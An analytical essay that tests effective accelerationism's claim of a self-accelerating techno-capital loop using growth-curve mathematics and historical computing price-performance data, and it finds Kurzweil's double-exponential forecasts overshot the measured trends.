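# Accelerating Returns and Hyperbolic Growth as Evidence for a Self-Improving Techno-Capital Loop

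## The accelerationist claim about growth, and the mathematics needed to judge it

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement of technologists, founders and investors who want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. It began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts and gained a following in Silicon Valley in 2023. Its best-known founder posts as Beff Jezos, whom Forbes identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, which is devoted to doing the most good. Effective accelerationists see effective altruism and AI safety as among their main adversaries, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name also draws on accelerationism, a current of thought that goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land, who pictured capitalism as an autonomous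 force that remakes society as it intensifies.

Accelerationists base their politics on a claim about how economies grow. They argue that technology raises output, output becomes capital, and capital buys more technology, so each turn of this "techno-capital loop" leads to a larger or faster one. If this loop exists and has run for centuries, it should have left traces in the price of computing, world population and world output. People can check for those traces without first settling whether acceleration is good.

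### What the movement's texts claim

The July 2022 *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points on the Beff Jezos newsletter, start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter rearranges itself to draw more energy from its surroundings. The *Notes* then claim that the universe as a whole favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this principle, and intelligence as a version of it that works on shorter timescales. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources toward whichever meta-organisms prove useful. The movement aims to hasten the "technocapital singularity", the limit toward which the process tends.

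The *Notes* contain no growth rate, data series or date. The word "exponentially" appears, but it describes how much more probable some futures are than others, not how fast anything grows. A reader could accept all the physics, which is a lot to accept, and still not know whether the argument implies that output should grow by 2% a year forever, grow faster and faster, or level off.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the site of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on October 16, 2023. Andreessen (2023) borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" and writes that the machine never ends and "spirals continuously upward". In the mechanism he describes, specialisation and trade lower prices, lower prices free purchasing power, and this creates demand that entrepreneurs meet with new goods. He then names the law of accelerating returns of Ray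 Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and states it as "Technological advances tend to feed on themselves, increasing the rate of further advance." In place of endnotes, the essay ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Kurzweil and Land and begins with the e/acc accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord.

Andreessen's one piece of evidence for the spiral is that in 2019, just before Covid, the world had more jobs, higher wages and higher living standards than ever before. But a quantity that grows by the same fixed amount each year also sets a new record every year, so a run of records cannot show that growth is speeding up. Fortune (2023) objected instead that the line about the upward spiral leaves out hundreds of years of market crashes. Those crashes are evidence against the word "continuously", but much weaker evidence against a long-run trend, because a slump of a few years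 hardly shows on a curve that covers centuries.

The one-line version of Kurzweil's law is also ambiguous. "Increasing the rate of further advance" could mean only that the yearly gain grows, or it could mean that the percentage growth rate grows too. A machine that improves by 10% every year gains 10 in a year when its speed is 100 and 100 when its speed is 1,000, so its yearly gain rises tenfold while the percentage stays the same. On the stronger reading, the percentage itself climbs to 15% and then 20%. Kurzweil intends the stronger reading. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he reports "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself rises exponentially.

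Andreessen also describes a growth loop that runs through population: abundance supports more people, more people have more ideas, and those ideas create more abundance. He thinks the planet could hold 50 billion people or more. But he also writes in the same essay that developed societies are depopulating and that the world population may already be shrinking, and he concludes that technology is the only lasting source of growth. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if wealth no longer increases the population, the loop can continue only if machines take the place of the additional people.

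The most striking numerical evidence for a self-accelerating economy comes from economists and forecasters outside the movement, who fit hyperbolic models to very long records of population and output. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, summarizes the classic case, the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that growth rates over the last million years had been roughly proportional to the population at the time. Neither e/acc text uses this work. The case for the loop therefore rests on three separate bodies of evidence: thermodynamics in the *Notes*, Kurzweil's law in the manifesto, and hyperbolic growth models from people who mostly did not set out to defend accelerationism.

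### Five premises

No single e/acc text sets out the whole argument. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Key technologies improve at an accelerating rate.
2. World population and output accelerated for millennia.
3. A feedback loop caused both.
4. The loop is still closed, or AI will close it.
5. The loop runs without human direction, and human direction harms it.

A loop is closed when each stage supplies what the next one needs. If progress depends on researchers, and a richer world does not produce more of them (human or artificial), the loop is open at that point, even if its other stages are fast. "Human direction" means deliberate choices by people or institutions that change a technology's pace or course. It does not include taking part as a worker, buyer or inventor, since nobody doubts that people do that.

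The premises can fail separately. Chips could become cheaper at an accelerating rate while the economy around them grew at a steady one. World output could have accelerated because of a few unrelated upheavals, such as farming and then steam power, rather than a single loop. Even a real, closed loop would not by itself show that steering it does harm. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor is self-reinforcing, and operators control it with rods. The e/acc case against top-down control therefore needs support that growth curves cannot provide.

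The claims about data and about the loop all use the word "accelerating", and several different curves answer to it.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers most of the shapes in this debate. Let A stand for the thing that grows: population, output, or some measure of technology. Then

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. On the right, k is a constant that sets the pace, and ε (epsilon) is the feedback exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is kA^ε. The exponent measures how strongly this rate depends on the size of A.

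When ε is zero, A^ε always equals 1, so the growth rate stays at k. This is exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. When ε is negative, the percentage rate falls as A grows; ε = −1 gives a straight line. When ε is positive, the percentage rate rises as A grows, so A grows faster and raises the rate further. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is super-exponential, and this form of it is hyperbolic.

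Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and the date takes only a few lines to derive. Collect everything with A on one side:

A^−(1+ε) dA = k dt

Add up both sides from the start, when A has the value A₀, to time t:

(A₀^−ε − A^−ε) / ε = kt

and rearrange:

A^−ε = A₀^−ε − εkt

The right side begins at a positive number and falls by the same amount every year, so at some date it must hit zero. But A^−ε is 1 divided by A^ε, and it can only reach zero if A goes to infinity. Setting the right side to zero gives the date, T:

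T = 1 / (εkA₀^ε)

The quantity kA₀^ε is the growth rate at the start, so the time left equals 1 divided by the product of the feedback exponent and that growth rate.

If A starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year, compounded continuously, then with ε = 0 it doubles every 35 years indefinitely. With ε = 0.55 it reaches infinity in 1 / (0.55 × 0.02), or about 91 years, and with ε = 1 it does so in 50 years. When ε = 1, A reaches 2 in year 25, 4 in year 37.5 and 8 in year 43.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … sums to 50 years. With ε = 0.55, the first doubling takes about 29 years and each later one takes about 68% as long as the one before, so the doubling times also have a finite sum, about 91 years.

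Weaker feedback delays the infinity but does not prevent it. In the same example, an exponent of 0.1 puts the infinity 500 years away, and 0.01 puts it 5,000 years away. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved a series of such cases by computer and also found that the infinity moves further away as the exponent shrinks toward zero and disappears only at zero. He wrote that he had been surprised to see a singularity appear merely from squaring A.

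This has led some to argue that explosive growth is the normal case, because exponential growth requires an exponent of exactly zero and an economy is unlikely to have exactly that value. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" for this reason. Ord replies that the knife-edge comes partly from the choice of equation. A real process need not follow a power of A, and other formulas allow other outcomes.

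Some growth theorists have ruled out explosive growth from the start. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a paper that considers an account of knowledge plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite future date and did not begin from nothing at a finite past date. A positive ε breaks the first condition and a negative ε breaks the second, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a simplified model need not hold for all time. He seems right, since a formula might describe ten thousand years of history well and fail afterwards. But the same objection weakens any forecast that takes the finite date at face value, because the model may no longer hold by the time it reaches infinity.

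### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

Between the exponential and the hyperbola lies another kind of growth, and Kurzweil's argument depends on it. The standard example replaces the power of A with a logarithm:

dA/dt = kA log A

The growth rate is now k log A. It rises without limit as A rises, so the growth is super-exponential, but the rate rises very slowly. Each doubling of A adds the same small amount to log A, whether A goes from 10 to 20 or from a billion to two billion. The growth rate therefore climbs in equal steps, one for each doubling, and the time that successive doublings take shrinks roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any finite number, unlike the sum of the halvings in the hyperbolic case, so A does not become infinite in finite time.

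Ord gives a general test for a singularity. If dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) stays positive, the time A takes to grow from its starting value to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. There is a singularity exactly when this integral is finite, as it is when f(A) is A raised to an exponent greater than 1. When f(A) is A log A, the integral grows as log log A, which increases slowly but without limit, so there is no singularity.

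The resulting curve is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If A starts at 1, its logarithm is zero and growth never begins, so Moravec adds 1 to the logarithm. With a 2% starting rate, the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.02A(1 + log A), and the solution is A = exp(exp(0.02t) − 1). The growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every 35 years. However, a small change to the equation makes A reach infinity at a finite date, as it does in hyperbolic growth. Moravec got this result by squaring the term in brackets.

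All four curves below start at 1 and grow by 2% a year at first.

| Year | Exponential (ε = 0) | Hyperbolic (ε = 0.55) | Hyperbolic (ε = 1) | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 3.46 | 10.0 | 4.30 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 4.09 | 50.0 | 5.28 |
| 90 | 6.05 | about 4,330 | infinite since year 50 | 156 |

In the row for year 25, the hyperbola with ε = 1 and the double exponential differ by less than 5%, which is well inside the error of most historical estimates. Someone with data only up to that year could fit either curve, even though the hyperbola reaches infinity 25 years later and the double exponential never does.

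Kurzweil knew the difference and chose the double exponential. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he shows that any power above 1 leads to a singularity. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, so he prefers the logarithmic form, which he explains as a network effect. Ord similarly suggests that A might be the number of researchers, and the logarithm a modest bonus each gets from the others' findings. Ord also warns that growth could easily fall out of this narrow range if ideas become harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work.

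Super-exponential growth can take other shapes too. In an example from Ord, a measure rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Its growth rate rises linearly, so the curve eventually outgrows every exponential, but it doesn't become infinite at a finite date and isn't a double exponential. Rising growth rates are therefore evidence of acceleration, but they aren't enough to identify a hyperbola.

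The choice of measure can also create or hide acceleration. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Neither scale is wrong, so a claim that "technology" accelerates means little until someone says what was measured and why that unit is the right one. A finite-date singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

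### S-curves

So far nothing has stood in the way of growth. In practice something usually does: bacteria run out of sugar, and a new product runs out of people who do not yet own one. The simplest equation for this is the logistic,

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where K is a ceiling. While A is tiny next to K, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation is hard to tell from plain exponential growth. At half the ceiling the bracket has fallen to one half, and so has the growth rate. Close to the ceiling growth nearly stops. Plotted over time, A traces a stretched letter S, and its steepest point, the inflexion point, comes at half of K.

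Suppose A starts at 1, k is 2% a year, and the ceiling is 100. After 100 years, the S-curve reaches 6.9, while an exponential with no ceiling reaches 7.4, a gap of 6%. After 200 years they reach 36 and 55, and after 300 years, 80 and 403. An observer with slightly noisy data would therefore have no good reason to suspect a ceiling during the first 100 years. The ceiling's height is even harder to detect. At year 50, curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 differ by less than 2%.

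An exponential record is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue, and the standard objection to any extrapolation is that the curve may be the lower half of an S. On its own, that objection is also weak, because it can be made about anything that is growing, at any time, and doesn't show when growth will slow. It is stronger when someone identifies the limit. Sandberg gives one for the very long run: even a civilisation that spreads through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so anything that needs matter or room must eventually fall behind an exponential. That limit is irrelevant to the next few centuries. Knowledge might have a nearer one if there are only so many useful facts to discover and each discovery makes the next one harder, though Sandberg thinks it less obvious that knowledge or culture has a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts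 that each particular method runs out but argues that a new one then replaces it.

Hyperbolic growth can level off in the same way. Ord expects a hyperbola to stop fitting sooner than an exponential, but not necessarily at a lower level. Because so much of a hyperbola's rise comes in its last few years, it might be accurate only briefly and still describe an increase of many orders of magnitude.

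### What "singularity" means

A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is the finite date at which a fitted growth curve goes to infinity. Writers on technology use the word more loosely, and Sandberg counted nine meanings in their literature. These include accelerating change in general; an "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 term for machines that design better machines; a horizon beyond which prediction fails; and the inflexion point of an S-curve, where acceleration turns into deceleration. The ninth is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think it plausible.

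Kurzweil, the writer most closely tied to the word "singularity", uses it to mean a point on a smooth curve at which the consequences become transformative, rather than in the mathematical sense. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* illustrates this with the growth of the early internet. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, also in three doublings, and that changed the world. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart. An exponential looks the same everywhere along its length, so no equation picks out Kurzweil's point, and its date depends on a judgement about what counts as transformative.

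Researchers who use finite-date models take the infinity as a sign that the model will break down. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally and compares it to singularities in physics, which mark where a theory fails because of something it left out. Sandberg quotes a similar view, that the fitted date signals an abrupt change of regime. This claims more than Ord's reading, since a model can break down either because the process changes form or because growth slows long before the date. The mathematics alone does not favour either explanation.

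The *Notes* describe the "technocapital singularity" as an asymptotic limit but give no equation, so the phrase could refer to an explosion or to a plateau. A hyperbola has a limit in time, at its finite date, and an S-curve has one in height, at its ceiling. Exponential and double exponential growth have neither. Andreessen is clearer, because he wants the spiral to continue "forever", which rules out a ceiling and, read strictly, a finite date. That leaves an exponential or a double exponential, which is close to Kurzweil's position but differs from the curve that Kremer and later modellers fitted to world population and output.

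## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the record of computing

Premise 1 is that key technologies improve at an accelerating rate, and Kurzweil has made the most detailed case for it. His main evidence is the price of computing, for which records go back more than a century. His critics mostly accept that computing has become enormously cheaper, but they dispute whether the percentage rate of improvement keeps rising and whether that rise could continue.

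### The law

Kurzweil stated the law in his 2001 essay as a set of claims about evolution, in which he includes technology. Methods from one stage help build the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers, and this feedback makes speed and cost-effectiveness grow exponentially. Success attracts money and effort, which adds a second level of exponential growth, so the growth rate itself rises. Each method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve and eventually reaches its limits, but a new one replaces it and growth continues.

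Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He can therefore trace the trend back to the machines of the 1890 US census and expect it to continue after the silicon chip. He proposed three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, as the sixth paradigm. The four past transitions are some evidence that a fifth will come, but the law of accelerating returns doesn't explain why a successor should be ready when the old method fails.

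### The equations

Kurzweil put these claims into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes V for computing power per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

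dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

This is the growth equation with a feedback exponent of zero, so W and V both grow exponentially. So far the loop produces a constant doubling time, and the growth rate does not increase.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

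N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The 2001 essay contains an earlier version with an algebra error. Its final formula raises an exponential in t to the power of t, which gives an exponential of t². The growth rate then rises linearly, so the curve isn't a double exponential. The 2005 version corrects this.

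The growth rate rises in this model, producing a double exponential, only because Kurzweil assumes that spending, N, rises. If spending stays flat, c₄ is zero and the model reduces to a plain exponential. The feedback between V and W does not determine how fast N grows. In the techno-capital loop, by contrast, the process is supposed to generate its own resources. If spending rose in proportion to computing power, dW/dt would be proportional to W², the feedback exponent would be 1, and W would follow the hyperbola that Kurzweil rejects, reaching infinity at a finite date.

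The model also assumes that computers produce the knowledge. Its equations contain no term for engineers or scientists, which is implausible for 1910, when people designed the machines and used them to add columns of figures. Kurzweil's example of the feedback is computer-aided design, which makes engineers faster but does not replace them. The equations would better suit a world in which AI systems do the research. Kurzweil also has data only on V, and the model sets W equal to V divided by a constant, so a good fit supports the shape of the curve but not the mechanism.

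Kurzweil considers V = c₁W a cautious assumption because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. He also tries a stronger assumption, dW/dt = C^W with C greater than 1, and finds that W becomes infinite at time 1/ln C. He sets this solution aside along with the others that reach infinity, and in his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer* he again denies that rates of change will become infinite.

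Some critics nonetheless think Kurzweil's claims imply an infinity. *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book by the historian Michael Bess, starts from his statement that the twentieth century's progress would fit into 20 years at the pace of 2000, adds further periods of 14 and 7 years, and argues that the series soon becomes absurd. If the periods kept halving, infinitely many would indeed fit before a finite date, but that would be hyperbolic growth, and Kurzweil proposes double exponential growth.

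### The 49 machines

Kurzweil's evidence in 2001 was a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing the speed that $1,000 bought after inflation. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and his points curved upward. He reported that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year around 2000. To these data he fitted a formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

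log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900, about 2.5 billion in 2000 and 10^16 in 2023. The doubling time it implies falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

The fitted formula can also be used to check the model. The model's equations make the growth rate proportional to N, the amount spent on computing. The growth rate in the fitted formula rises by a factor of 3.4 over the century, so spending should have risen by the same factor. Kurzweil's appendix puts spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would mean roughly $300 billion a year in 1900. But manufacturers built only about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s, according to the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). Spending must have grown thousands of times more than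 the model allows, and the growth rate rose far less than the model would predict from that increase. One explanation is that each improvement took more effort than the last, which the equations leave out.

Nordhaus also built a larger record of computing, with 253 devices going back to manual arithmetic. He measured how fast each device did a standard set of tasks and divided that speed by the cost of owning and running the device. The tasks were at first only addition and later the mixed tests that computer scientists use. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

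Nordhaus's record shows abrupt breaks rather than a smooth curve. Before 1945, his regression finds that costs fell by 0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no decline. The trend then breaks, most likely around 1944, and computing power per dollar begins doubling about every year and a half. The doubling time lengthens to 3.2 years in 1975–85, falls to 11 months in 1985–95, and lengthens slightly after that. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. Only the two speed-ups, around 1945 and 1985, are clearly significant.

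The two records differ most in the early decades. Kurzweil's three-year doubling gives about thirteen doublings between 1910 and 1950, while Nordhaus's rates give fewer than four. Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data before 1945, and with so few machines from that period, the choice of which to include matters a good deal. This is a problem for Kurzweil because later growth looks accelerated only in comparison with the slow growth in the early part of the chart. Nordhaus's data also show acceleration over the whole century, but most of it comes from a single break when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones.

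Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) ran the best statistical test of these shapes in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They took six long series, covering data storage, transmission and calculation and the cost of each, and kept only the points that set a new record. They rejected a single exponential for all six series and estimated a feedback exponent above zero in each. They then compared a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two plain exponentials joined at a break. The two-piece exponential scored best in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve fits best.

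Nagy and colleagues don't endorse the two-piece curve as a forecast, since a trend that has broken once may break again. Their result is good evidence that the growth rate of information technology was higher late in the record than early in it, but weak evidence for any particular law. Their data come from a collection published in 2006, so data from the years since provide a separate test.

### The chart of milestones

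Kurzweil applies the law far beyond computing. In the essay he notes that the first steps of life took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, early human tools tens of thousands, and the World Wide Web only a few years. He plots the age of each milestone against the time to the next, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs down toward the present.

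Much of that line comes from the way the chart works. The gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the time since the first event, so an event from ten years ago can't be followed by a million-year gap. On a chart that runs from billions of years to a few, the points have to slope downward. If someone picks events from a billion years ago down to ten years ago, each a tenth as old as the one before, then each gap is 90% of the event's age, and the points form a perfect line whatever happened in history. People tend to choose events roughly this way because they remember recent ones in more detail. An author in 1900 would have listed the telegraph and the railway, and the line would have pointed to 1900.

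*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* reports that a list of events by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who worked independently of Kurzweil, follows a curve very similar to Kurzweil's. This partly answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his case, but it doesn't remove the recency problem, since both men looked back from about the same date. The agreement also poses a problem for Kurzweil, because the curve that fits Panov's list is a hyperbola with a singularity around 2027, and Kurzweil's own model rules out a singularity at a finite date.

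The physicist Theodore Modis used similar data to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he took thirteen sets of milestones from scientific sources and used the gaps between equally important ones to measure how fast complexity grew. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked. In a later update, he noted that the exponential had predicted major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The S-curve predicted the next one around 2033, and he said it might include AI. Modis (2026) still thinks the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow.

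This test has the same flaw as the data, because whether a milestone appeared in 2015 depends on what counts as one. Someone compiling the list a century from now might well put the rise of AI in the 2010s. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, also made firmer predictions. He argued that a technology with a serious effect on society has usually reached 7 to 13% of its final level, so trends like those Kurzweil cites could grow by at most another factor of about 14. He put the ceiling for internet use outside the United States and the European Union at 33% of the population. Well over half of those people were online by the early 2020s, and computing power per dollar has grown far more than fourteenfold since Kurzweil's 2005 book. Modis is right that exponential growth ends, but his method for estimating the limit has done worse than Kurzweil's extrapolation.

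### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection to the law in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware is not enough, because human-level AI also needs software. AI Impacts' outline of their argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none would succeed by 2045. They argued that the first would be slowed by a "complexity brake", the tendency of a subject to become harder as people learn more about it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among its neurons. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes another, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy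 would not be enough to simulate flight.

If each advance takes more computing as knowledge accumulates, the right side of Kurzweil's equation dW/dt = c₂V has to be divided by a positive power of W. The feedback exponent then falls below zero, and knowledge grows more slowly than an exponential. The objection therefore challenges the model's central assumption, and a record of cheaper chips can't refute it, because the chips may have improved only through growing effort.

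Kurzweil agreed from the start that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, but he argued that the tools of brain science also improve exponentially. He cited the Human Genome Project. Critics had calculated from the early speed of sequencing that it would take thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The example shows that improving tools can finish a fixed task much sooner than early progress suggests. It is less relevant to understanding the brain, because nobody knows in advance how much work that will take.

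The complexity brake may be real in neuroscience, but it has been a poor forecast of AI progress. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil pointed to language models that write essays and computer code and pass bar exams, and AI has advanced much further since. Engineers built these systems by training large neural networks on a great deal of data, without first working out how the brain does the same things. This is the third of Allen and Greaves's routes.

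### Did the doubling time keep shrinking?

Kurzweil's formula implies that the doubling time should have fallen from 1.2 years in 2000 to just over one year in 2010 and about eleven months in 2023.

Progress in ordinary processors, by contrast, slowed after 2005. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching the test scores of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, to their prices. Computing power per dollar doubled about every 1.5 years in 2000–05 and every 3.4 years in 2005–15. In 2015–22 the pace corresponded to a doubling every 21 years. That last figure is raised by one of the four tests, on which costs rose; the other three alone give about eight years.

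Much of the slowdown came from the end of Dennard scaling, the relationship by which smaller transistors also used less power. Until about 2004, it let engineers double the number of transistors on a chip without making it hotter. After that, chips could no longer run faster without overheating, so clock speeds stalled and manufacturers put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead. More cores help with many tasks at once but do little for a single task that has to run in sequence. In Coyle and Hampton's data, single-task speed therefore grew more slowly from around 2005, while the total amount of work a chip could do kept growing at its old pace until about 2015.

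Graphics processing units (GPUs) did better. Engineers designed them to draw images by doing thousands of simple calculations in parallel, and training neural networks requires the same kind of work. In Coyle and Hampton's figures, GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years up to 2015 and every 3.7 years after that. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average doubling time of 2.46 years in the same data. GPUs took over as CPUs slowed, so one could call them the new paradigm that Kurzweil promised, although they are still flat silicon chips and their price fell more slowly than that of CPUs had in the 1990s.

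The pace has picked up since. In Epoch AI's latest figures, the performance per dollar of AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025 rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It barely improved until mid-2024, then rose rapidly as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out to a doubling about every 1.7 years.

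Kurzweil's own update gives the fastest recent figures. He writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, when *The Singularity Is Near* appeared, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. He counts only the best price available in each period, which helps to explain why his rate is faster than the others. Even so, his formula predicted an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the increase he found. He describes his new chart, which runs from 1939 to 2023, as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line represents plain exponential growth.

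Kurzweil also says in his book that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing power as in 1959. Together the two figures imply an average doubling time of about 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and 16 months after that, so on his data growth after 2005 was a little faster than the earlier average. But it was slower than the one-year doubling he reported around 2000, and under the formula growth should have sped up from there.

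| Period | What was measured | Source | Doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | All computers | Nordhaus | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–65 | All computers | Nordhaus | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–75 | All computers | Nordhaus | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–85 | All computers | Nordhaus | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–95 | All computers | Nordhaus | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | All computers | Nordhaus | 1.1 | 1.2 |
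| 2005–15 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 2015–22 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2005–23 | Best available price | Kurzweil | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2023–25 | AI chips sold | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The formula's doubling times, given for the middle of each period, fall steadily, while the measured ones rise and fall with no clear trend after 1945. The formula matches the measurements best around 2000. Kurzweil fitted it then, at the end of the fastest twenty years in the record.

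Part of the recent improvement comes from lower-precision arithmetic. A chip can store each number in 32 bits, 16, 8 or fewer, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise, which neural networks tolerate well. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the cost of a fixed amount of 16-bit computing falls by 30% a year, halving about every two years. When each chip is measured at the lowest precision it supports, the cost falls by 41% a year and halves in about 1.3 years. Chip makers have gone from 32 bits down to 4, and only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, so this source of progress is an S-curve close to its ceiling. Epoch AI's latest measure largely removes the effect by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits used for each number.

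Higher prices also offset some of the gain in speed. Del Sozzo and Fleming (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years while launch prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar doubled about every two years. Memory capacity and the speed of memory access doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A chip that can calculate faster than its memory can supply data will be idle part of the time, so gains in peak speed overstate the gains in actual use.

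### Two dated forecasts

In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. He estimated that power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he lowered the estimate to 10^16 but kept the date.

Companies spent more on Nvidia's H100 than on any other chip in 2023. According to Epoch AI, it cost about $30,000 and can do at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 3.3 × 10^13 operations a second for $1,000, or about 1/300 of the forecast. With 8-bit numbers, it is about 1/150. Adjusting the $1,000 for inflation since 2001 would narrow either gap by less than half. The comparison is fair to Kurzweil because the H100 is best at the simple calculations used in neural networks. His projections from 2000 onward assumed calculations of this kind, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

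Even $1,000 worth of Google's TPU v6e, released in 2024, provides less than a fortieth of the forecast computing power at 16 bits. That chip has the best performance per dollar in Epoch AI's table when priced at what Google pays to have it made. At one doubling every 1.7 years, the H100's gap would not close until the late 2030s. Kurzweil's main text in 2005 was more cautious than his appendix. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, while the formula gives about a hundred times more by then. The current trend points to around 10^15 calculations per second at that time.

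The H100 is more than a 10,000-fold improvement on the formula's value for 2000, so a forecast of steady yearly gains would have been much further off than Kurzweil's. His forecast failed because he expected doublings to come faster and faster, which is the part of his law that distinguishes it from ordinary exponential growth.

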